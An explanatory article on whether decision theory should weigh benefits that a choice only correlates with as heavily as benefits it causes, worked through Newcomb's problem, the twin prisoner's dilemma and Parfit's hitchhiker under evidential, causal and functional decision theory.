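# Acausal benefits in decision theory: should gains that a choice does not cause count the same as gains that it does?

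## Choices that come with gains they do not cause

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Usually the reason for an act is what it causes. You carry an umbrella, for example, because it keeps you dry. But some acts are correlated with good outcomes that they don't cause. Someone who is good at predicting people may have rewarded you yesterday for a choice you make today, or someone who thinks exactly as you do may be making the same choice in another room.

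An *acausal benefit* is a good outcome that an act does not cause, but that you have more reason to expect if you choose the act, or that would hold if you chose it. A *causal benefit* is a good outcome that the act helps to bring about. Philosophers have argued since 1969 over whether a rational agent should give acausal benefits any weight. Neal (2026) reports in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that they have not reached a consensus.

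### Acts, states and expected value

In an example from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student must decide whether to study for an exam. Studying and not studying are her *acts*. Passing and failing are the *states*, the ways the world may turn out. An act and a state together determine an *outcome*, such as passing after a dull week. An outcome's *utility* is a number that measures how much she wants it. A state's *probability* is her degree of confidence that it will occur. The *expected value* of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

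Suppose she puts passing without fun at 1, failing without fun at −8, passing with fun at 5 and failing with fun at −2. She notices that not studying is better whether she passes (5 against 1) or fails (−2 against −8), so she goes out. Her mistake is ignoring that studying changes her chance of passing. If that chance is 90% when she studies and 20% when she does not, the expected value of studying is 0.1 and that of not studying is −0.6.

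Everyone in the debate agrees about the student, but they disagree about cases where an act is correlated with a state it does not influence.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. Two boxes are in front of you. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor with an excellent record has already examined you and predicted your choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that you would take both. Nothing you do now can change what is in it.

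| | The million is in the opaque box | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Neal lists the conditions that most versions of the problem leave unstated: the predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future, you play only once, you care only about the money, and you have plenty of time to think after she has filled the boxes. Her predictions must also be accurate for you in particular, given everything you know about yourself. Neal illustrates this last condition with a game-show contestant who told the predictor only that she was a graduate student in philosophy. If the contestant knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about what the box contains, so the puzzle no longer arises.

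According to Benford (2010), a physicist who published with Newcomb, Newcomb would have taken only the opaque box because he saw no point in fighting a godlike being. Nozick leaned towards taking both boxes, and remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious but that people divide almost evenly over what it is. Readers of *Scientific American*, where Martin Gardner described the problem in 1973, were less evenly split. Nozick went through their letters for Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Of the first 148 that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. Most of the others objected to the set-up, and five proposed some form of cheating.

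### The twin and the driver

A choice can also come with gains it does not cause when there is no predictor. In the prisoner's dilemma, two people who cannot communicate must each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the other player is your psychological twin, who weighs the same considerations in the same way, and you both know this. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set the payoffs at $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. You have every reason to think that your twin will cooperate if you do, but you also know that your decision has no effect on hers.

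Those sums are the same as in Newcomb's table, with "the twin cooperates" in place of "the million is in the opaque box". *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) argues that the two problems have the same structure. In its version of the dilemma, each prisoner can take or leave a visible $1,000, and if he leaves it, the other prisoner receives a million. If you and I are the prisoners, I get my million if and only if you leave your thousand. In Newcomb's problem, I get my million if and only if a predictor forecasts that I will leave mine. In both cases, nothing I do affects whether I get the million.

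Lewis then argued that the forecast need not come before the choice, as long as the choice does not influence it. One good way to forecast what someone will do is to put a replica of them in a replica of their situation and watch. Another person in the same predicament is already such a replica, though perhaps a poor one, so the twin is a kind of predictor. Lewis thought this made Newcomb's problem less fanciful, since prisoner's dilemmas are common in real life.

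The third case, from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), has a different order of events. Your car breaks down at midnight in a desert. You flag down the only other driver and promise her a large reward if she takes you home, where you keep your money. But you cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or your tone of voice gives you away, and you never do what you believe will be worse for you. Once you are home, paying would be worse for you. You therefore know that you would not pay, the driver can tell, and you spend the night in the desert. Parfit argued that you cannot simply decide to keep the promise, because you cannot decide to do what you know you will not do. On the theory of self-interest that he was examining, it would be rational to make yourself trustworthy and still irrational to hand over the money.

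Later writers raised the stakes and gave the case its usual name, Parfit's hitchhiker. In the version on the Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* page, you are close to death in the desert and the driver is Paul Ekman, an expert at reading brief facial expressions. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in the city, she detects lies with 99% accuracy, and being left to die is as bad for you as losing $1,000,000. Once you are safe at the cash machine, you must decide whether to pay. Paying then does not cause the rescue, which has already happened, but the driver rescues people she expects to pay.

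### Evidential and causal expected value

Two theories dominate the debate. Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), you choose the act with the best expected outcome given that you perform it. Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), you choose the act whose expected effects are best, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, brings out exactly where they part by sorting the facts that matter into two groups. Let *K* stand for a full description of the facts that your act does not influence, and *C* for a description of those that it may influence. *P* is probability, and *V* is the value of the resulting outcome. The *evidential expected value* (EEV) of an act *A* is then

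$$\mathrm{EEV}(A)=\sum_{K}P(K\mid A)\,\sum_{C}P(C\mid K,A)\;V(K,C,A)$$

and its *causal expected value* (CEV) is

$$\mathrm{CEV}(A)=\sum_{K}P(K)\,\sum_{C}P(C\mid K,A)\;V(K,C,A).$$

The vertical bar means "given". The formulas differ only in how they weight the facts outside your influence. EEV uses the probability of those facts given that you do *A*. CEV uses their unconditional probability, so it does not rate an act higher for indicating good circumstances that the act does not cause. Both formulas count in full what the act causes. They agree in the student's case because passing the exam belongs to *C*.

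The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces another way to write CDT to a letter that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker sent Lewis in 1972. Stalnaker weighted each outcome by the probability of the conditional "if I were to do *A*, this state would hold." Since taking one box would not change an earlier forecast, the probability of "if I were to take one box, the million would be there" is the probability that the million is there. In Newcomb's problem, Stalnaker's version is therefore equivalent to the formula above.

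Now let the predictor be right 99% of the time, whichever choice a person makes, and count utility in dollars. The only fact in *K* that matters is whether the million is in the opaque box. Its probability is 0.99 given that you take one box and 0.01 given that you take both. So

$$\mathrm{EEV}(\text{one box})=0.99\times 1{,}000{,}000+0.01\times 0=990{,}000$$

$$\mathrm{EEV}(\text{both boxes})=0.01\times 1{,}001{,}000+0.99\times 1{,}000=11{,}000.$$

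Under EDT you take one box, and by a wide margin. For CEV, write *p* for your unconditional probability that the million is there:

$$\mathrm{CEV}(\text{one box})=1{,}000{,}000\,p$$

$$\mathrm{CEV}(\text{both boxes})=1{,}001{,}000\,p+1{,}000\,(1-p)=1{,}000{,}000\,p+1{,}000.$$

Taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead, whatever *p* is.

The value of *p* depends on how likely you think you are to take both boxes, as Gallow points out for a similar game. If you are sure you will take both, *p* is 0.01, and the causal expected values are $10,000 for one box and $11,000 for two. If you are sure you will take one, *p* is 0.99, and the values are $990,000 and $991,000. A causalist compares the two acts at a single value of *p* and always finds that taking both is worth $1,000 more. An evidentialist uses a different value of *p* for each act, and so compares $990,000 for one box with $11,000 for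 two.

The clash arises even when the predictor is barely better than chance. With these prizes, EEV is higher for one box once her accuracy passes 50.05%. Lewis gave the general threshold as (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the smaller prize divided by that of the larger. The clash also arises when your partner is not a perfect twin. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes an ordinary prisoner's dilemma in which you are 80% confident that your partner will choose as you do. If both confess, each serves five years; if both stay silent, each serves one; if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight. You should expect four years in prison given that you confess, and 2.4 given that you stay silent. EDT therefore favours silence, while a causalist confesses, since confessing saves you three years if your partner confesses and one year if she does not.

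The hitchhiker case is different because neither EDT nor CDT gives you a reason to pay once you reach the cash machine. You already know that the driver has rescued you, so the probability of the rescue is 1 whether you pay or not, and both formulas compare losing $1,000 with losing nothing. A driver who can tell from your face that you won't pay leaves you stranded. The gain depends on what you would do, but by the time you act, your act is no longer evidence for it.

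Causalists justify taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem by *dominance*, which means that one act is better than another in every state that the choice does not causally affect. If the million is there, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking one pays $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both pays $1,000 and taking one pays nothing. Lewis held that it is rational to take the thousand however reliable the predictor is, because taking it does not affect whether you get the million.

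The student with the exam also reasoned column by column, and she was wrong. Causalists reply that her act influenced the columns and that the act in Newcomb's problem does not. Evidentialists also require the states to be *probabilistically* independent of the acts, meaning that neither act makes any state more or less probable. The columns of Newcomb's table fail that test, so evidentialists think causalists repeat the student's mistake. Nozick set out a second table whose columns, "she predicts correctly" and "she predicts incorrectly", pass the test. In that table, taking one box pays $1,000,000 if she is correct and nothing if she is not, while taking both pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, so neither act dominates. But with the contents of the box already in place, your choice helps to determine whether the prediction was correct, so causalists reject those columns and think it is evidentialists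 who repeat the student's mistake.

In Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about what they are choosing between. One-boxers see a choice between a million and a thousand. Two-boxers think that the million either already awaits them or does not, and that they have no choice about whether they get it.

Under a third theory, *functional decision theory* (FDT), you choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or someone models it. If you follow FDT, you take one box, cooperate with the twin and pay the driver.

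Suppose we change Newcomb's problem so that the predictor waits until you have chosen and then fills the opaque box according to what she saw, making one mistake in every hundred games. Your act now helps to cause the million to be there. EEV and CEV are both $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, so a causalist also takes only one box. Robert Heppe, one of Gardner's correspondents, thought that Newcomb's problem is a game of this sort, in which you move first and in the open. The probability of the million given each act is the same in both games, but in Newcomb's version the act does nothing to put the money there. The dispute is over whether the million that goes with taking one box still counts as a reason to take one box, and as strong a reason as if the act caused it.

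## What it means to give acausal benefits equal weight

Equal weight is a claim about quantities, so it needs a measure of how much of an act's value is acausal. Gallow's formulas, which follow the philosopher Brian Skyrms, supply one. EEV and CEV differ only in how they weight *K*, the facts that your act does not influence. The *acausal part* of an act's value is the difference between the two:

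$$\mathrm{EEV}(A)-\mathrm{CEV}(A)=\sum_{K}\big[P(K\mid A)-P(K)\big]\;V(K,A).$$

Here *V*(*K*, *A*) is the expected value of doing *A* when *K* holds, which is the inner sum in both of Gallow's formulas. The square bracket is the change in your confidence in *K* that doing *A* would justify. If an act gives you no news about the facts outside your influence, every bracket is zero and EEV equals CEV. The acausal part is positive when the act indicates better circumstances than you expected and negative when it indicates worse ones, so equal weight applies to acausal losses as well as gains.

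All these probabilities are your own, given everything you know. Neal distinguishes them from the frequencies an outside observer would quote. For example, Parfit's hitchhiker already knows at the cash machine that the driver has rescued him, so paying brings him no acausal benefit.

### A close case

Gallow sets a version of Newcomb's problem on a game show. Behind one door there is $10,000 for certain, and behind another there is either $1,000,000 or nothing. Ordinary contestants may open only one door, but you are a celebrity playing for charity and may open both. Before filming, the producers had AI bots analyse your social media, and they put the $1,000,000 behind the second door only if the bots predicted that you would leave the $10,000. The bots are right just 51% of the time, whichever choice a contestant makes.

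The probability of the million is 0.51 given that you open one door and 0.49 given that you open both. EEV is therefore $510,000 for one door and $500,000 for two. CEV depends on *b*, your probability that you will open both. Your unconditional probability for the million is 0.51 − 0.02*b*, which makes CEV $510,000 − $20,000*b* for one door and $520,000 − $20,000*b* for two. Subtracting gives the acausal parts:

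| Your probability of opening both | One door: CEV | One door: acausal part | Both doors: CEV | Both doors: acausal part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $510,000 | $0 | $520,000 | −$20,000 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | +$10,000 | $510,000 | −$10,000 |
| 1 | $490,000 | +$20,000 | $500,000 | $0 |

The acausal part of each act depends on what you expect to do. If you are already sure that you will open both doors, doing so tells you nothing new, so its acausal part is zero, and opening only one would be good news. If you are sure that you will open only one, opening both would be bad news. But the gap between the two acausal parts is $20,000 in every row. The CEV of opening both doors is always $10,000 higher than that of opening one, because the second door adds $10,000 whether or not the million is there.

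The table also shows that CEV can include value that an act does not cause. In the bottom row, the $490,000 for opening one door comes entirely from a million that you did nothing to put there, weighted by its unconditional probability. The same amount appears in the CEV of opening both doors, so it cancels when you compare them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Hedden has suggested renaming CDT "counterfactual decision theory", on the grounds that its guiding idea is to favour options that would have good outcomes if you took them, which is not quite the same as favouring options with good effects. Gallow considers the new name unnecessary.

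### A sliding weight

Suppose we multiply the acausal part by a weight *w* before adding it to the rest:

$$\mathrm{value}(A)=\mathrm{CEV}(A)+w\,\big[\mathrm{EEV}(A)-\mathrm{CEV}(A)\big].$$

With *w* = 0 you rank acts by CEV, as causalists do, and with *w* = 1 you rank them by EEV, as evidentialists do. With *w* = 0.25, a dollar of acausal gain counts as much as 25 cents of causal gain. The weight is part of neither theory, although Nozick later used similar weights in earnest. We use it here to show how much acausal gains must count to justify a particular choice.

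In Gallow's game, opening one door has a CEV $10,000 lower than the alternative, but its acausal benefit is $20,000 higher. You should open just one door if 20,000*w* is more than 10,000, that is, if *w* is more than 0.5.

In the standard Newcomb problem with a 99% accurate predictor, a much smaller *w* is enough to favor taking one box. Taking one box has a CEV $1,000 lower than taking both, but it raises the probability of the million from 0.01 to 0.99, an acausal gain of $980,000. Taking one box is therefore better when *w* exceeds 1,000/980,000, or about 0.001.

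The general rule is short. Let *R* be the predictor's accuracy, and let *r* be the smaller prize divided by the larger. You should take one box if

$$w>\frac{r}{2R-1}.$$

When *w* is 1, this becomes Lewis's condition that the accuracy must exceed (1 + *r*)/2. The table applies the rule to several games in which the larger prize is $1,000,000.

| Predictor's accuracy | Smaller prize | Weight needed to favour one box |
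|---|---|---|
| 99% | $1,000 | more than 0.00102 |
| 90% | $1,000 | more than 0.00125 |
| 60% | $1,000 | more than 0.005 |
| 51% | $1,000 | more than 0.05 |
| 51% | $10,000 | more than 0.5 |
| 99% | $900,000 | more than 0.918 |

Taking one box in Newcomb's problem is therefore very weak evidence that someone gives acausal benefits equal weight. The 89 readers who favoured one box in their letters about Gardner's column could have given the same answer whether they valued an acausal dollar at a fifth of a cent or at a full dollar.

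Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Neal thinks many people would still take one. Someone might take both boxes at 60%, as Nozick presumed, but only one at 99%. This person follows neither CDT nor EDT, since under CDT you take both boxes in both games and under EDT you take one. On the sliding scale, the pattern corresponds to valuing an acausal dollar at between a tenth of a cent and half a cent. A simpler explanation may be that, as Neal points out, it is easier to think of yourself as an exception when the predictor is less accurate.

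The last row of the table is a much better test of equal weight. With $900,000 in the transparent box, EEV is $990,000 for taking one box and $910,000 for taking both, so an evidentialist leaves the $900,000 behind. A committed one-boxer might well hesitate here. Some of that hesitation might be ordinary caution, since taking both boxes guarantees $900,000 and the calculations assume that every dollar is worth the same to you. But some of it might come from giving acausal benefits much less than equal weight.

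### Some weight, equal weight and the same kind of reason

Three claims are easy to confuse: that acausal benefits count for something, that they count as much as causal benefits of the same size, and that they give the same kind of reason to act.

To hold that acausal benefits count for something, you need only a *w* above zero. Even a small weight can conflict with CDT. At 0.002, you would leave $1,000 behind in the standard problem, although taking it is the dominant act. Lewis thought the right weight was zero. He objected that decision theory without causation has you seek "good news about matters which you have no control over". If he was right, giving such news less weight does not make it sensible to seek. An evidentialist, however, sees no reason to reduce the weight below 1. A weight between 0 and 1 therefore needs a separate justification, which neither side's main argument provides.

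Giving acausal benefits equal weight means setting *w* = 1. If the predictor fills the box only after you choose, taking one box *causes* the probability of the million to be 0.99 instead of 0.01, which is worth giving up any visible prize below $980,000. With *w* = 1, you would give up just as much in Newcomb's original game, where she fills the box before you choose. With *w* = 0.5, your limit would still be $980,000 when she fills the box afterward, but only $490,000 in the original game.

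The claim that causal and acausal benefits are the same kind of reason is about why they count. Richard Jeffrey, whose work is the standard source for EDT, came close to making it. In a passage that Gallow quotes, Jeffrey saw no effective difference between preferring something as an act and preferring it as a news item, because you make the news. His formula averages over every state, weighting each by its probability given the act. It does not separate *K* from *C*, so it cannot discount one group of facts.

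You can accept equal weight without going as far as Jeffrey. You might think that a causal benefit gives you a reason because you bring it about, and that an acausal benefit gives you a reason because of what your choice indicates, but still count equally large benefits of either kind equally. People often treat reasons of different kinds as equally strong, such as a promise to one friend and another friend's urgent need. So an opponent who shows that causal and acausal benefits differ in kind must still show that the acausal ones weigh less.

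### Means and ends

Silas Barta argued for equal weight in *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* (2010), a post on the online rationality forum LessWrong whose larger aim was to explain moral feelings. Barta thought it too strict to demand a later payoff from every decision, and wrote that "we need to count acausal 'consequences' (SAMELs) on par with causal ones (CaMELs)". The abbreviations stand for "subjunctive acausal means-end links" and "causal means-end links", and the idea comes from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*. Both kinds of link connect your choice with whether you achieve a goal, but in a SAMEL the choice does not cause you to achieve it.

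One reader complained that Barta had never specified a decision theory. Barta answered that the post was about theories that give weight to SAMELs. The reader replied that "non-zero" is a very broad category, and Barta repeated that acausal consequences should count as much as causal ones. The reader's objection matters because "some weight" and "equal weight" can lead to different choices in Gallow's game, though they lead to the same choice in the standard Newcomb problem.

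Barta's equal weight differs slightly from setting *w* to 1. The main example in the post is a hitchhiker whom Omega, a perfect predictor, rescues only if he will later pay one cent. Once he has woken up safe, the acausal part of paying is zero, so paying leaves him a cent worse off whatever weight we give that part. Barta still thought that he should pay. To reach that answer, we have to measure the benefit by a *subjunctive link*, which holds when something would be the case if you acted in a certain way, whether or not the act causes it. If the hitchhiker were someone who refused at this point, Omega would have left him in the desert. Like evidentialists, Barta wanted full weight for benefits that an act indicates, but he also wanted it for benefits that an act no longer indicates because the agent already has them.

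On either version, giving acausal benefits equal weight leaves the utilities of outcomes the same and changes only the probabilities or links that connect acts with outcomes. A wholly selfish person can therefore accept it. Barta contrasted two explanations of why a rescued hitchhiker pays. The hitchhiker may care about Omega's gain as well as his own, or he may care only about himself but decide in a way that takes acausal benefits into account. Barta preferred the second because it does not have to assume that the hitchhiker cares about Omega for Omega's own sake.

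Another explanation, from a reader who disliked the post, keeps standard decision theory but changes what the hitchhiker values. This reader argued that people hate breaking promises and are bad at lying. The driver can see from the hitchhiker's body language that he probably means what he says, so she takes him to town. He then pays because breaking his word would be worse for him than losing the money. On this account, avoiding a broken promise is a causal benefit of paying, so a causalist can recommend it.

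The two explanations agree about this hitchhiker, but they make different predictions in the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs that Yudkowsky and Soares use, cooperating costs you $1,000 and gives the other player $1,000,000, whatever she does. A causalist who cares even slightly about her, valuing each of her dollars at more than a tenth of a cent, will cooperate even if she is a stranger whose choice has nothing to do with his. A selfish person who gives acausal benefits equal weight will defect against that stranger. He cooperates only when his cooperation makes hers more probable by over a tenth of a percentage point, as it does with a psychological twin.

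### Widening the word "cause"

Another of Barta's readers wondered whether we could drop the distinction between causal and acausal benefits by saying that an act is causally linked to a consequence if it increases the number of worlds in which that consequence exists. Acausal benefits would then count as causal. Barta saw nothing wrong with saying in everyday speech that taking one box causes the money to be there, but pointed out that decision theorists use "cause" more narrowly.

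Under the wider usage of "cause", the million counts as an effect of taking one box, so it moves from *K* to *C* in Gallow's formulas. In the standard problem, CEV then equals EEV, as it does in the game where the predictor waits. The acausal part of each act is zero, so *w* has no effect, and a causalist who adopts the new usage takes one box. But she has no reason to adopt it unless she already thinks that the million should influence her choice. The original disagreement therefore becomes one about which sense of "cause" to use in decision theory.

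Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, expects experts to dismiss this kind of proposal as a verbal trick, on the grounds that a new label cannot make an irrational act rational. Michael Dummett made such a change of label, as Price and Liu (2018) recount in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*. In 1954 Dummett imagined finding that an envelope never contained a bill if he said "Click!" before opening it. If this went on for months and he could find no ordinary explanation, he thought, it would be rational to keep saying it. He called the link "quasi-causal" because he held that a cause cannot come later than its effect. By 1964 he was defending the same sort of act under the name of backward causation.

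Price and Liu turn the example into a Newcomb problem by supposing that it costs Dummett tuppence to say "Click!". The envelope either contains a bill or does not, and either way he saves tuppence by keeping quiet. A causalist pays if the link is causal and keeps quiet if it is only quasi-causal, even though the envelopes, the bills and the months of experience are the same under either description. Dummett later said that if someone wants to know whether such an act makes sense, it would be a cheat to answer by explaining how we use the word "cause".

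Price and Liu still think the example is a problem for causalists. If a causalist identifies causes by some independent test, such as that they never come later than their effects, she must explain why a rational agent should respect that test when the people who say "Click!" end up richer. If she instead identifies causes by asking which acts are rational for the sake of which outcomes, she must decide whether saying "Click!" is rational before she can know what causes what, so her beliefs about causes cannot guide that decision. Price and Liu favour this second understanding of causation. They conclude that taking one box is rational, and that whether we call Newcomb's problem an exception to CDT or a case of strange causation is only a matter of terminology.

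This is a serious challenge to giving acausal benefits no weight, and it holds even if "influence" keeps its narrow sense. Causalists would still have to explain why influence in that sense should matter to a rational agent when a reliable correlation does not.

The wider usage of "cause" would also need a limit. Price and Liu imagine a world where smoking is harmless but a gene disposes people both to smoke and to get cancer. People who give up smoking to lower their risk have the gene as often as smokers do, so they lose the pleasure of smoking and gain nothing. If every correlation counted as causation, we would have to say that giving up smoking prevents people from having the gene. Both evidentialists and causalists need a way to distinguish correlations that an agent can exploit from those she cannot.

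Counting worlds does not settle the hitchhiker's case either. If you count only the worlds in which the driver has already rescued you, paying does not increase the number in which you survive. It does so only if you also count worlds in which she has yet to decide, including those in which she goes on to leave you in the desert. You already know that she did not leave you there, so anyone who thinks you should pay must explain why those worlds should still count. Calling the rescue an effect of the payment does not explain this.

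## Which non-causal links can carry a benefit

Calling a benefit "acausal" means that the act doesn't cause it, but leaves open how the two are linked. Decision theorists have proposed three links. The act may correlate with the benefit, the benefit may depend on the decision procedure that produces the act, or it may depend on a policy that you could have adopted before observing anything. A benefit may count as a gain under one of these accounts but not another, so two people who both count acausal benefits the same as causal ones can still disagree about what to do.

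Yudkowsky and Soares have a convenient way to compare the theories. To evaluate an act, you imagine a world in which you perform it and ask how good that world is. The theories differ in which facts you let change when you imagine it. In Gallow's notation,

$$\mathrm{value}(A)=\sum_{K}P_A(K)\;V(K,A),$$

where *P*<sub>A</sub>(*K*) is the probability of *K* in the imagined world where you do *A*. Under CDT this is just *P*(*K*), and under EDT it is *P*(*K* | *A*). Once you have settled which facts vary with your choice, the formula gives their value full weight. The hard part is settling which facts those are.

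### Correlation, procedure and policy

An act and a fact *correlate* for you when learning that you perform the act would change your confidence in the fact. Under EDT, this correlation is the link that matters, whatever its source, provided that it remains after you account for everything else you know.

*Subjunctive dependence* is narrower. In Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, two physical systems that compute the same function both subjunctively depend on that function. If two working calculators each add 6288 and 1048 and one displays 7336, you can be nearly sure that the other does too, though neither affects the other. There is no such link between the colours of two calculators that both happen to be pink, because if one had been green, the other would still be pink. Yudkowsky and Soares treat causation as a special case of subjunctive dependence, since a scribe who copies down a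 calculator's display would have written something else if the display had been different. Under FDT, you count a benefit if it depends in this way on the output of your decision procedure. Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory uses the same kind of link.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to every observation you might make. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, you find the policy that looks best by the probabilities you had before observing anything, then do what it prescribes for what you actually observe. A benefit can therefore count even if it would arise only in a situation you already know you are not in.

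Predictions can correlate with people's choices without depending on their decision theories, and a predictor's record can be the same either way. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, draws a causal diagram of Newcomb's problem with an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction, but none from the act to the prediction, because the prediction comes first. A predictor might rely only on facts such as age, sex and education, or she might also watch for things that a person's decision theory influences, such as eye movements or brain activity.

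Sjölander asks how well people would do on average if a policy-maker made everyone adopt the same decision theory. He assumes that the predictor is accurate enough for evidentialists to take one box. Let Δ be the increase in the probability that she predicts "both boxes" when the policy-maker installs CDT instead of EDT. Causalists then do better if and only if

$$\Delta<\frac{\text{small prize}}{\text{large prize}}.$$

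With the usual prizes, the threshold for Δ is 0.001. Evidentialists end up $979,000 richer on average if Δ is 0.98, and causalists end up $1,000 richer if it is zero. A predictor who bases her predictions on people's diplomas could have an excellent record in today's population and still have a Δ of zero, because she would not notice if someone changed their decision theory.

Sjölander's arrow is an ordinary causal one. It explains why a causalist might want someone to train her as a one-boxer before the predictor arrives. But once she is in front of the boxes, no arrow leads from her act to the prediction, so she has no causal reason in this diagram to leave the $1,000.

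### FDT's rule in the twin dilemma

Causalists can model an act precisely using a method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. You draw a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. You then set the variable for your act, cut the arrows that lead into it, and recompute the variables downstream. Everything else stays as it was. Pearl writes this operation as "do", and people often call it graph surgery.

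Yudkowsky and Soares use the same operation for FDT but apply it to a different variable. Let *V* be the utility of the outcome, *x* what you have observed, and *F*<sub>x</sub> the output of your decision procedure when it receives *x*. The three theories tell you to choose the act *a* that maximises

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{EDT:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\big(V\mid \mathrm{Act}=a,\;x\big)\\
\text{CDT:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\big(V\mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{Act}=a),\;x\big)\\
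\text{FDT:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\big(V\mid \mathrm{do}(F_x=a)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

where 𝔼 stands for expected value.

In the twin dilemma there is nothing to observe, so you can write *F* for the output. The graph has arrows from *F* to your act and to your twin's act, and from both acts to your payoff. If you set *F* to "cooperate", you and your twin both cooperate, and you receive $1,000,000. If you set *F* to "defect", you both defect, and you receive $1,000. You therefore cooperate.

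A causalist instead intervenes on her own act. This cuts the arrow from *F* to her act and leaves the twin's choice unchanged, so on her calculation defecting pays $1,000 more than cooperating.

None of this requires a signal between the two rooms or an influence on the past. FDT doesn't recommend defecting for the extra $1,000, even once you are sure that both of you will cooperate. If you follow FDT, you imagine defecting by imagining that your procedure outputs "defect", and in that world your twin defects too. Yudkowsky and Soares answer a similar worry about Newcomb's problem. They think it is a mistake to vary the act while holding the procedure's output fixed, like imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 although the sum is still 7336.

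The same method applies to an imperfect twin. Suppose the other player runs your procedure with probability *s* and otherwise decides independently. Setting *F* to "cooperate" then gains you $1,000,000*s* and costs you $1,000, so you should cooperate if *s* is above 0.001. EDT gives the same answer if the shared procedure is the only source of the correlation. But suppose the correlation comes from growing up in the same town, where some families teach cooperation and others do not. If your choice is still evidence about the other player's, EDT counts that evidence in full. FDT ignores it, unless the upbringing works by giving you both the same decision procedure.

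### When you already know the outcome

EDT and FDT lead to the same choice in the twin dilemma, though for different reasons. But they lead to different choices in Parfit's hitchhiker, because the hitchhiker already knows he has been rescued when he decides whether to pay.

At the cash machine, you refuse to pay under both EDT and CDT because the rescue is already certain. Under FDT, you use the observation that you are safe in the city only to identify which output you are choosing, which is what your procedure does when given that information. You do not use it to update the probability of the rescue.

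Suppose that the driver predicts correctly 99% of the time, whether you would pay or refuse, and that dying in the desert is equivalent to losing $1,000,000. If your procedure's output is "pay", you have a 99% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance of dying, so the expected loss is $10,990. If the output is "refuse", you have a 99% chance of dying, and the expected loss is $990,000. Under FDT you therefore pay, even though you are already in the city and can see that you have survived.

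Yudkowsky and Soares then discuss Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts in the million if and only if she predicts that you would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Suppose you see both boxes full. Under EDT and CDT, you compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and take both boxes.

Under FDT, you choose what your procedure outputs when it observes that both boxes are full. Suppose you would take both boxes if you found the large one empty. If the output for full boxes is "take one", you have a 99% chance of $1,000,000 and a 1% chance of finding the large box empty and leaving with $1,000, for an expected $990,010. If the output is "take both", you have a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, for an expected $11,000. So you take one box, because when you imagine taking both, you imagine a world where the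 large box is probably empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent Newcomb problem have the same structure. In both, someone gives you a benefit worth $1,000,000 if she predicts that you will give up $1,000 after receiving it. Yet many people would pay the driver, while the usual view is that you should take both transparent boxes. One explanation they suggest is that refusing to pay the driver means betraying someone who saved your life. If that is why people pay, the hitchhiker problem is poor evidence for functional decision theory (FDT), since a causalist who hates betraying people would pay too. Without this moral element, as in the transparent Newcomb problem, giving up the $1,000 loses most of its intuitive support. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a philosopher's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, holds that taking both transparent boxes is rational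 because it guarantees you $1,000 more than taking one, even though nearly everyone who takes one leaves with a million.

Some defenders of FDT answer that you may be the predictor's simulation of the real player looking at full boxes. If so, leaving the $1,000 causes the predictor to put in the million for the real player. But the benefit is then causal, so a causalist who cares about the real player's winnings can give the same answer. The answer also requires a predictor who runs detailed simulations, so it doesn't cover the driver in the desert, who only reads your face.

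Ignoring what you see can be much worse than losing $1,000. In another case, you must take one of two boxes, and you can see a live bomb in the left one. The right one is safe but costs you $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right box. Under FDT, you should take the left box, which saves you $100 but kills you in the explosion, because an agent whose decision procedure outputs "left" on seeing a bomb will almost never see one.

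In other cases an evidentialist sees a benefit and a functional decision theorist does not. Suppose you have heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to your house. An honest but greedy predictor knows whether the rumour is true and can foresee how you would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. She sends the letter only if you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and will not pay. Yudkowsky and Soares call this case XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "exactly one of the two".

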